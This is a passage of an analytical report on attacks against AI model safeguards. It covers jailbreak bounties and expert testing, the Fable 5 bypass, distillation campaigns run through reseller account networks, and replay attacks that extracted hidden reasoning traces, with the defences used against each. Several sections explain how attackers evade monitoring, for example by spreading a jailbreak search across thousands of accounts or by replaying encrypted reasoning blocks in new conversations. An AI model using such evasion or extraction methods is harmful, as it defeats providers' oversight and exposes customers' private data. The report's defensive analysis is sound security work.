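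The evidence on robustness is weaker than the attempt counts suggest. At the older design's rate of 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, testers would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries came at random, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The difference from the two-stage system's result is indistinguishable from chance. The testers' rewards and half the questions also changed between campaigns.

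A zero in the table does not prove that a system is safe either. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but the bounty participants may not have been the strongest attackers available.

### Hours of expert work

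The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures safeguards by how long its own specialists need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert effort on the later model. According to Computer Weekly, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

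But the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the gain applies only to certain models and kinds of request. Protection still varies between companies, as the UK government acknowledged when it announced the findings.

Several hours is much less than the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the people, models, questions and standards of success were all different. In either case, an attacker has to spend the time only once. Someone who has found a universal jailbreak can use it on many questions or share it with others, who need no skill to use it. Expert hours therefore measure how long a safeguard delays the first success. After that, protection depends on how soon the provider notices.

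### What a search leaves behind

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which the Institute published in February 2026, that a fully automated search found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and also defeated GPT-5's input classifier. The search is hard to stop by checking requests one at a time, but it often triggers the classifiers as it runs, so they conclude that providers also need to monitor batches of traffic.

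Blocked requests are a good signal because honest users produce few of them. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, a customer who sends a thousand requests will have 0.5 blocked on average. If the errors were independent, ten blocks would be almost impossible. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar contrast to separate testers from people who had joined the bounty for free use of the model. They counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their requests blocked, a hundred times the ordinary rate.

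Errors are not independent, however. Sharma and colleagues saw false positives rise more noticeably on chemistry questions than in general traffic, so a chemistry teacher or a company that sells laboratory software may trigger the classifiers repeatedly. A provider that counts blocks has to compare each customer with others who do the same kind of work, or have someone read the requests before it closes the account.

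Spreading the search over many accounts hides it from any monitor that counts blocks per account. A search of 300,000 requests, about the size of the public demonstration, would produce 15,000 blocks if 5% of the requests were blocked. On a single account, that many blocks would be impossible to miss. Divided among 24,000 accounts, as many as the distillation campaigns used, the search would average 12 or 13 requests and less than one block per account. Honest customers sending as many requests in total would get about 150 blocks, so the search still produces a hundred times the normal number. However, a monitor can detect this excess only if it can identify those accounts as a group or recognise the requests as variations on one another.

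The signal also disappears once the attacker finds a technique that works, because the blocks stop. The provider therefore has to catch the search while it is under way or find it later in its records. A provider can also charge for blocked requests, which makes a long search more expensive even if nobody notices it.

### Repair after discovery

If a determined attacker will eventually find a gap, the provider can try to close it quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this by taking a few examples of a newly observed jailbreak, using a language model to generate many similar ones (a step called proliferation), and retraining a classifier on the results. This substantially reduced the success of both the jailbreaks the classifier had seen and unfamiliar ones, with only a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. Proliferation was important for getting this result from only a few examples.

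The formula at the start assumes that the safeguard stays the same for all $N$ attempts, as it did in the public demonstration. If the provider responds rapidly by retraining the classifier after the first few successes, an attacker may have to start the search again. But a careful attacker will not report the attack, so the provider must first learn of it some other way.

Anthropic had to make such a repair in public in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside the restricted Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards to withhold advanced help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

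The US government learned of their findings and on 12 June applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In a statement that day, reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The model had been unavailable for about 18 days.

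Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the Amazon technique only got requests within that margin past the classifiers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison with other models is the right test, because a jailbreak adds little to an attacker's abilities if a freely available model will do the same work without one.

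The episode also showed that there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. A technique that needs many retries scores lower than one that works the first time, so a safeguard can lower the score just by making attackers try more often.

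Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A persistent user might still get past it occasionally, although Anthropic says the resulting responses may be too vague to help an attacker. The tradeoff is more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so the affected programmers still get an answer.

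## Account networks used to copy Claude, 2025–2026

A provider can retrain a classifier to block a jailbreak because it can describe what it wants to block. Distillation requests are harder to describe, because Anthropic would answer many of them if they came from a different customer. Anthropic objects to who sends the requests and what they do with the answers, and a distiller hides both by using thousands of accounts.

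Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, for what it calls national security reasons. A Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers in bulk has to get them through accounts in other names. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges (an exchange is a request with its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including those three. These are its figures for the campaigns whose size it disclosed:

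| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
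| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Rebuilt coding sessions, grading of answers |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Answers and reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces, grading and cleaning of data |
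| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning traces |

The periods differ too much for a total of the rows to be meaningful, so daily averages are easier to compare. Alibaba's daily average was about 1.6 million exchanges, DeepSeek's in July was 860,000, Moonshot's was 250,000, Zhipu's was 200,000 and Xiaomi's was 20,000.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. In it, Anthropic counted over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The September count also covers most of that period. If the letter's figure was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day compared with 640,000 before. Either Alibaba's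 traffic more than tripled within weeks, or Anthropic later recognised older traffic that it had missed, in which case a provider's first count of a campaign can be several times too low.

### How the networks are built

Most of the accounts belonged to resellers. Anthropic calls their networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans. The networks spread requests over Anthropic's own API and the cloud companies that also sell Claude, so no single closure stops the requests. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If distillation made up a tenth of such a network's traffic and were spread evenly across its accounts, nine-tenths of each account's history would be other customers' ordinary requests.

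Resellers get accounts wherever checks are light. Anthropic found that they most often exploited its schemes for education, security research and start-ups, and has tightened verification for all three. Stolen API keys can also keep working for a long time. In a separate hacking case that Anthropic describes, the intruder used one for about three weeks.

Alibaba's first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, shows how operators try to stop providers from linking their accounts. It used residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from unrelated households. Its disposable email addresses shared no domain or contact to trace, and its virtual payment cards gave accounts different card numbers. A provider that compares only network addresses, emails and card numbers might mistake the pool for thousands of unrelated users.

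Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, presumably because all three companies bought access from the same reseller.

### Requests per account

Anthropic's February totals come to about 670 exchanges per account, over a period that it did not give. Its later figures allow estimates per day:

| Operation | Calculation | Exchanges per account per day |
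|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million ÷ 3,500 accounts | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 ÷ 273 accounts ÷ 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 ÷ 1,500 accounts ÷ 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | 300,000 ÷ 5,380 accounts ÷ 10 days | Under 6 |

Zhipu's row covers only one step of its operation. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the whole operation in the same ten days. If all of them went through the same 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 exchanges a day.

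Even 860 requests a day is only one every 100 seconds. An account with the limit in Anthropic's sample response, 4,000 requests a minute, could have sent Alibaba's entire peak-day traffic in twelve and a half hours. New accounts have lower limits, but the operators did not need to approach them. A casual user might send fewer than six requests a day, while a developer using a coding agent, which calls the model again after every step, can easily send several hundred in a working day.

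A much stricter limit would not have helped. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts on its busiest day, not many more than the 25,000 that Anthropic says Alibaba used in the spring. The cap would also have stopped many honest developers from working, and it would not have affected Moonshot's relay.

Averages can hide a few very busy accounts, which a limit would catch. Moonshot's earlier campaign made 3.4 million exchanges with only hundreds of accounts, so it averaged at least 3,400 per account, five times the overall February average. Anthropic has not published how the requests were distributed among accounts, so it's hard to tell how many accounts an ordinary volume alarm would have found.

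### Linking the accounts

The volume becomes obvious only when the provider groups the accounts that belong together. Finding them is a statistical problem of its own, because $n$ accounts make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or about 500 billion pairs for a million accounts. If one in a million pairs of unrelated accounts shares some suspicious feature by chance, a search for that feature would produce about 500,000 false links. If the provider also requires a second feature that is equally rare and independent of the first, it can expect less than one false link.

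In its February disclosure, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which software sends each new request to whichever account has capacity. Accounts managed this way tend to speed up, slow down and stop together. Timing is weak evidence on its own because many honest companies schedule their jobs for midnight or the top of the hour. A shared payment card is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to be a coincidence.

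Similar prompts also link accounts, because a distiller typically writes a template and has software fill in thousands of variations. From coordinated accounts and repetitive prompts, a provider can infer that there is probably one operator, but not what the operator wants. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to deceive lonely people, not to train a model. It ran fake personas on more than 20 dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic found that the studio, like distillers, had used resellers and many throwaway accounts. To identify distillation, a provider also has to check what the requests ask for, such as whether they ask Claude to write out its reasoning or grade another model's answers.

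Links between accounts may lead only to a reseller, so identifying the company behind the requests requires more evidence. The strongest evidence Anthropic has described is request metadata, the technical information sent with the text, which it says led to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Someone could falsify such details, but a company trying to hide has no reason to put its own employees' details in its requests.

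Anthropic attributed one campaign to MiniMax, citing metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and a match between the timing of the traffic and the company's public product roadmap. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. Many legitimate customers also switch on launch day, so the change is weak evidence of who was responsible. But it shows that the operator followed Anthropic's releases closely, and that a defence fitted to one model's traffic may be out of date a day after the next model launches.

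### Bans on whole organisations

After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. This is why Anthropic prefers to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts. Banning accounts one at a time does little damage unless the provider acts quickly or replacements are expensive, because an account making 860 exchanges a day provides about 6,000 in a week. Once Anthropic knows the organisation, it can search all its traffic for the same prompts and metadata, close every matching account at once and watch for new ones. Closing the accounts together may also make it harder for the operator to work out which behaviour gave each one away.

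The second pool shows the weakness of this approach, which is that a ban on an organisation reaches only the accounts the provider has linked to it. An operator can keep a reserve of accounts that have never shared a card, address or prompt with those in use. Anthropic gave a size for the first pool but not for the second. The 25,000 accounts in the June letter suggest that the second pool may have been much larger than the first, unless the two disclosures count accounts differently.

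Closing accounts can also harm bystanders. If an account depends on a stolen key, closing it can interrupt the business of its real owner, who is a victim. A reseller's other clients are less sympathetic because they also bought unauthorised access, but they have nothing to do with the distillation.

### Other companies' customers

Some of the requests came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted training data from them.

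According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar but was more selective. It checked incoming requests for text that identified particular coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and relayed requests from selected users of those tools to Claude Opus. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, MiMo, then replayed their saved sessions to Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to gather more sessions from foreign developers, because most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending.

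Relaying gives the distiller free prompts from customers, which are realistic because the customers are doing real work. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, writes that good prompts are now often the hardest part of a training set to obtain.

Relaying real people's questions also makes detection harder. A template sent 100,000 times leaves an obvious pattern, but questions from 100,000 people are as varied as ordinary traffic. PRADA, the early detector described above, had the same trouble with attackers who used genuine photographs. At under six requests per account per day, neither the volume nor the content of a single account's requests would look unusual. The provider can still look for evidence of how the requests reached it, such as shared infrastructure, and for anything the relay adds to the text.

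A company might relay requests to give customers better answers than its own model can, so relaying does not prove that every exchange became training data. Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges. The 300,000 relayed requests are just over 1% of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot.

For the customers, the main harm was to privacy. The relayed material included working passwords, internal company documents and the names and email addresses of hundreds of people. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Claude to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, believing it was Kimi. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that the same conduct by an American lab would be "a large privacy scandal", according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed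 User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

### How good the evidence is

All these counts and attributions come from Anthropic. It describes the attributions as high-confidence but has not released the logs, the metadata or its counting method, so outsiders cannot check them. If Anthropic counted everything that passed through a reseller's account, a laboratory's total may include exchanges from the reseller's other clients. The number of exchanges also depends on the kind of work, because an agent may need dozens to finish one programming task.

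Anthropic has an interest in how people see the matter, which is a reason to want outside confirmation of its figures. It competes with these companies, and they charge less. Fortune (2026) gives the price of a million output tokens as $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $50 for Claude Fable. In its June letter, Anthropic also asked Congress to penalise Chinese labs that distil American models and to close loopholes in chip export controls. This interest doesn't make the figures false, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public takes a legal risk if it invents them.

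There is a little outside support for Anthropic's accusations. Anthropic says that in some of the February cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and US security agencies made similar accusations shortly before the September report. Neither the companies nor the agencies are neutral, but they may have seen traffic that Anthropic could not.

The accused companies have said very little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond when Bloomberg contacted them outside business hours. Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (The Business Times, 2026). In June, it had also not answered the state-run Global Times, whose article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026)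 instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies in September.

China's commerce ministry has been blunter, saying there was "no factual or legal basis" for the accusations and threatening countermeasures if the United States acted on them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier statement by the ministry as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In its introduction, CSET notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The claim that distillation is widespread is largely true, but it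 does not address the stolen cards and false identities.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The ministry was responding to a more specific charge from Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. Within days of Moonshot releasing Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, he accused the company of distilling Fable to build it, CyberScoop reported. The model came close to the best American ones on several tests. Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models.

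The public evidence for this was that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Lambert considers this a typical result of training on another model's text, particularly its reasoning. But the name "Claude" does not show which Claude model the text came from or who collected it. Some of it could have come from transcripts on the open internet.

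Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims, and some to K3's own technical innovations. The timing also counts against Kratsios's account, because Fable 5's suspension in June meant it was available for only about two and a half weeks before K3 appeared. Lambert concludes that training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3.

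Anthropic's September report does not support the claim about Fable either. It says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Opus. The only company it describes as trying to distil Fable is Zhipu, which gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards. Kratsios may have had other information. Based on public information, Moonshot quite likely trained on Claude's answers, but Fable is unlikely to have contributed much to K3.

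### How much the copying helped

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation brings large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it has not said how large the gains are. Lambert attempted an independent estimate in February, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible and probably the work of a small team. For Moonshot and MiniMax he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this was enough to make a real difference, because the open model Olmo 3, which he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of comparable training examples.

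The September figures make part of that judgement out of date. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times the number that Lambert called negligible.

Still, Lambert doubts that volume is a good measure of benefit. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers makes the student model worse, and the best teacher is sometimes a smaller model than expected. Copied answers are mostly useful in an early stage of training, when the student imitates worked examples. Lambert estimates that this stage typically uses around a million prompts. Much of a leading model's later improvement comes from reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

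Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues more strongly that the copied examples only give reinforcement learning a starting point, and that cutting Chinese companies off from American models would not slow them much. DeepSeek showed with its R1 work that a model can learn to reason without such examples, although less efficiently. Beren also points out that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write down their reasoning, and that Chinese companies could do the same at home. He says openly that Zyphra trains on other models' output.

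Copied examples can make reinforcement learning much faster even when a model could learn without them. Reinforcement learning has no successes to strengthen if every attempt at a problem fails. With 16 attempts at each problem, a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt solves 1.6% of problems at least once, while a model with a 10% chance solves 81%. The weaker model would need about 1,700 attempts at each problem to reach 81%. Copied examples that raised the chance from 0.1% to 10% would therefore save about 99% of the attempts at the outset, though the advantage shrinks as the model improves.

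That saving matters most to a company short of computing power. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since the teacher's owner runs the expensive model and the customer pays only for the answers. Export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so those companies have a stronger reason than most to use distillation. According to Interconnected, a separate blog, losing access to it would be a temporary setback, worst for independent AI companies and milder for large technology groups with plenty of their own data. Anthropic attributes the rapid progress of Chinese labs "in significant part" to American models. The public evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence that distillation saves time and money.

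### Where legitimate use ends

Anthropic reserves the word "illicit" for distillation campaigns that are covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. The White House makes a similar distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended distillation as a way to make smaller, more efficient models in the same week that he accused Moonshot. Lambert worries that the phrase "distillation attacks" obscures this distinction. He argues, in an essay summarised in bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), that the phrase groups a common method with identity fraud and jailbreaking, and that bills in Congress reflect the same confusion, which hurts American companies that build on Chinese models.

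His distinction is useful because some of the accusations are more contested than others. Few people would defend paying with stolen cards or passing customers' private conversations to another company without telling them, but training on answers that a customer has honestly paid for is more disputed. AI companies' terms have long forbidden customers to use answers to build competing models, but Lambert knows of no action against smaller developers who did so. Music publishers also accuse Anthropic of training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic says is fair use. The legal questions are different, but critics can fairly ask why Anthropic's own output deserves more protection than the lyrics.

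Heavy use alone does not prove copying, because an authorised customer can use a model just as heavily. Copying can also happen indirectly, through another company's model. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, released in July. Moonshot publishes such models for others to build on. If Kimi K2.5 was trained partly on Claude's outputs, some of what it learned from them may have reached Inkling even if Thinking Machines never opened a false account.

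## Extraction of hidden reasoning from OpenAI and Anthropic models, 2026

Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek tried to collect Claude's reasoning traces as well as its answers in the summer of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning traces. An OpenAI customer normally sees the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and the model's exchanges with any tools it used. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, explains that a trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially valuable for training another model.

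Suppose, for example, that a student model sees only that 37 × 48 = 1,776. It has to learn to produce all four digits from the question alone, and may memorise them instead of learning to multiply. A trace might show that 37 × 50 is 1,850, that 37 × 2 is 74, and that the difference is 1,776. Each step is easier to learn than the whole calculation, and the same steps work for other numbers.

In training, a student that has only the question $x$ and the answer $y$ minimises $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. A student that also has the trace, made up of tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, minimises

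$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

The first term trains the student on every step of the work, and the second trains it to produce the answer from the finished work. A trace may also include the teacher's mistakes and how it detected them, which a polished answer usually omits. A summary outlines the method but leaves out most of the steps.

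### Encrypted reasoning in the customer's hands

On a long task, the model needs its earlier reasoning again whenever the customer sends a message or a tool returns a result, even if that reasoning is hidden from the customer. The provider can store the reasoning on its own servers or have the customer's software send it back with the earlier messages.

OpenAI and Anthropic both took the second course. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI encrypts the reasoning so that the customer can't read it, then gives the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with each later request. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to store the reasoning, which also suits customers with zero data retention.

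Operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out in plain text. They could do this without breaking the encryption because OpenAI's servers had the key and would decrypt a block for the model even when it arrived in the wrong conversation. Security engineers call this a replay attack, because the attacker resends a genuine message in a setting its creator did not intend.

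Anthropic had the same problem. It says Moonshot saved the "signatures" that came with Claude's reasoning, then used new sessions to get Claude to turn them back into full reasoning traces. A distiller could therefore collect ordinary answers first and extract the reasoning behind them later.

The flaw also put customers' privacy at risk. One route at OpenAI allowed a person who had another user's encrypted reasoning to recover its contents. If the model had been working on that user's software, the reasoning might repeat passwords or confidential code. An outsider would first have to obtain the encrypted reasoning, but an unauthorised reseller could keep all of its clients' encrypted reasoning because it passes on their traffic.

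According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*, a group of academic and industry researchers disclosed related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2026, after the companies had changed their services to limit the problem.

### OpenAI's July case

OpenAI disclosed a distillation campaign against its own models on 30 September 2026, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The earliest activity it found was a low volume of requests on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that further investigation linked similar prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and that OpenAI had fully disrupted it by 28 July.

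Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports instead that the number of suspicious users climbed to 15,000 by 28 July, which would mean the operation almost quadrupled within days of the spike. In The Tribune's version, OpenAI may have found accounts that were already active. This seems more likely, because investigators who have a pattern to search for usually find older and quieter accounts that used it.

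The 4,000 users sent an average of four requests each over the two days, so a limit on requests per account would not have stopped them. OpenAI could connect them because their prompts were similar. This similarity makes extraction easier to detect than ordinary distillation, which can consist entirely of sensible coding questions. Hardly any honest customers need a model to decode an encrypted block from another conversation, but many ask a model to explain how it reached an answer, so a crude filter for requests about reasoning would flag a lot of them.

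It is unclear how much the operators obtained. OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and did not publish a success rate or name the targeted models. Even if all 16,000 requests had worked, they would have produced far fewer examples than the million or so prompts that Lambert considers typical for training on worked examples. But the 16,000 requests were made over only two days, and the operators may have been about to expand.

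OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether everyone involved was working for the same actor. It gave no evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

### A search across 12,000 techniques

The requests in OpenAI's July spike shared a pattern, which suggests that the operators had already settled on a method. Anthropic says that one laboratory searched for a method by testing over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then scaled up the few that worked.

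Fourteen accounts could send the 12,000 requests for a search of this size in one day, if each matched the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, about 860 exchanges per account. If only one technique in a thousand worked, the laboratory would still have 12 to choose from.

As with jailbreaks, the refusals mostly stop once the search succeeds. The requests then become repetitive, which gives the provider a second chance to detect the extraction. Waiting for this repetition gives the provider stronger evidence, but by then it may already have revealed thousands of traces, compared with almost none if it had caught the search.

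### Binding reasoning to its context

The most direct repair is to make an encrypted block useless outside the setting that produced it. One standard way to do this is with a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. Suppose the server attaches the tag

$$T = \mathrm{MAC}_k(c, u, h, m)$$

to each encrypted block $c$, where $k$ is the secret key, $u$ identifies the user, $h$ is a fingerprint of the conversation up to that point, and $m$ identifies the model. When the block comes back, the server computes the tag again from the current user, conversation and model. If any of them has changed, the tags don't match and the server discards the reasoning.

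After the July campaign, OpenAI strengthened the separation between users, workspaces, organisations and families of models, and closed the route to other users' reasoning. With GPT-6.2, released in November, it also tied reasoning to the conversation history. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that if someone rewrites an earlier message, the system drops the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read the new models' reasoning.

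These restrictions stop different attacks, and each leaves a gap that the others have to cover:

| Reasoning bound to | What this prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| User or organisation | Recovering another customer's reasoning | Replaying reasoning from one's own account |
| Conversation history | Moving reasoning to a new conversation, or changing the messages before it | Asking for it later in the original conversation |
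| Model | Having a less protected model read it | Asking the model that wrote it |

Binding the signatures to the conversation would have stopped the method that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, but binding them to the user alone would not have if Moonshot replayed them through the accounts that had received them. All three restrictions together still don't stop a user from persuading the model to repeat its reasoning in the original conversation. The model needs that reasoning to continue the task, so the provider also has to stop the model from copying it into its answer.

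OpenAI therefore trains its models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, while still explaining their answers when a user has an ordinary reason to ask. Some classifiers check incoming requests for such attempts, and others check the model's output. After the July campaign, OpenAI added checks that hold back streamed text if it might expose reasoning. Holding text back is much better than blocking it late, because every sentence that gets through can be used as training data.

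An attacker could try to extract the hidden reasoning through the instructions an AI agent writes to outside tools, such as a search query or a command for a program, as well as through the model's visible answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes classifiers that scan these instructions before the customer's software receives them. In September OpenAI was still working on checks against attacks through tool output, and on giving models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own services. Until partner-hosted models have those protections, attackers have a good reason to target them instead.

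Anthropic has said less about its repairs. A spokesman told reporters in August that the company had "begun building short-term mitigations" for replay. OpenAI has warned that any system with portable or replayable reasoning may face similar risks. It shared its findings with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### What the repairs cost customers

Binding can inconvenience honest developers. Some shorten old messages to save money, or switch to a cheaper model partway through a task. If the provider then discards the earlier reasoning, the new model may have to redo it at the customer's expense.

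O'Shei objects more broadly that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. A trace isn't always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but he argues that it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. A customer who can't see it may not notice until the agent has done damage.

This is a good argument against hiding reasoning, but a weaker one against the repairs. OpenAI's customers were already supposed to see only summaries, and binding doesn't take those away. The provider can still read the full trace and look for signs of trouble, but the customer has to trust it to do so, and the provider knows much less than the customer does about what the agent is supposed to be doing.

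Three US security agencies, CISA, the NSA and the FBI, have recommended that providers go further and change the responses they give suspected distillers, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies say a provider can limit the depth of the reasoning, vary its answers, reach the same correct result by different routes or make the style inconsistent. It can also move suspects to a less capable model without telling them.

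Choraria, Savani and Varshney (2026) describe similar methods, called "antidistillation", which alter a model's reasoning traces so that a student model trained on them learns less. The methods are meant to preserve the original model's performance.

Secret changes have an advantage over bans, because an operator who doesn't know they've been noticed has no reason to switch accounts. They are also much harder on customers whom the provider suspects by mistake. These customers could appeal a ban, but if they unknowingly get a worse model, they may just conclude that the product is bad. A provider should therefore have strong evidence before making secret changes.

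### The November tests

OpenAI published tests of its new safeguards on 20 November 2026, three days after it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It used six different attacker models to generate attacks automatically and adapt them to the target's responses. One set of attacks tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, and another tried to obtain reasoning from the request that the model was currently answering. The success rates are averages:

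| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

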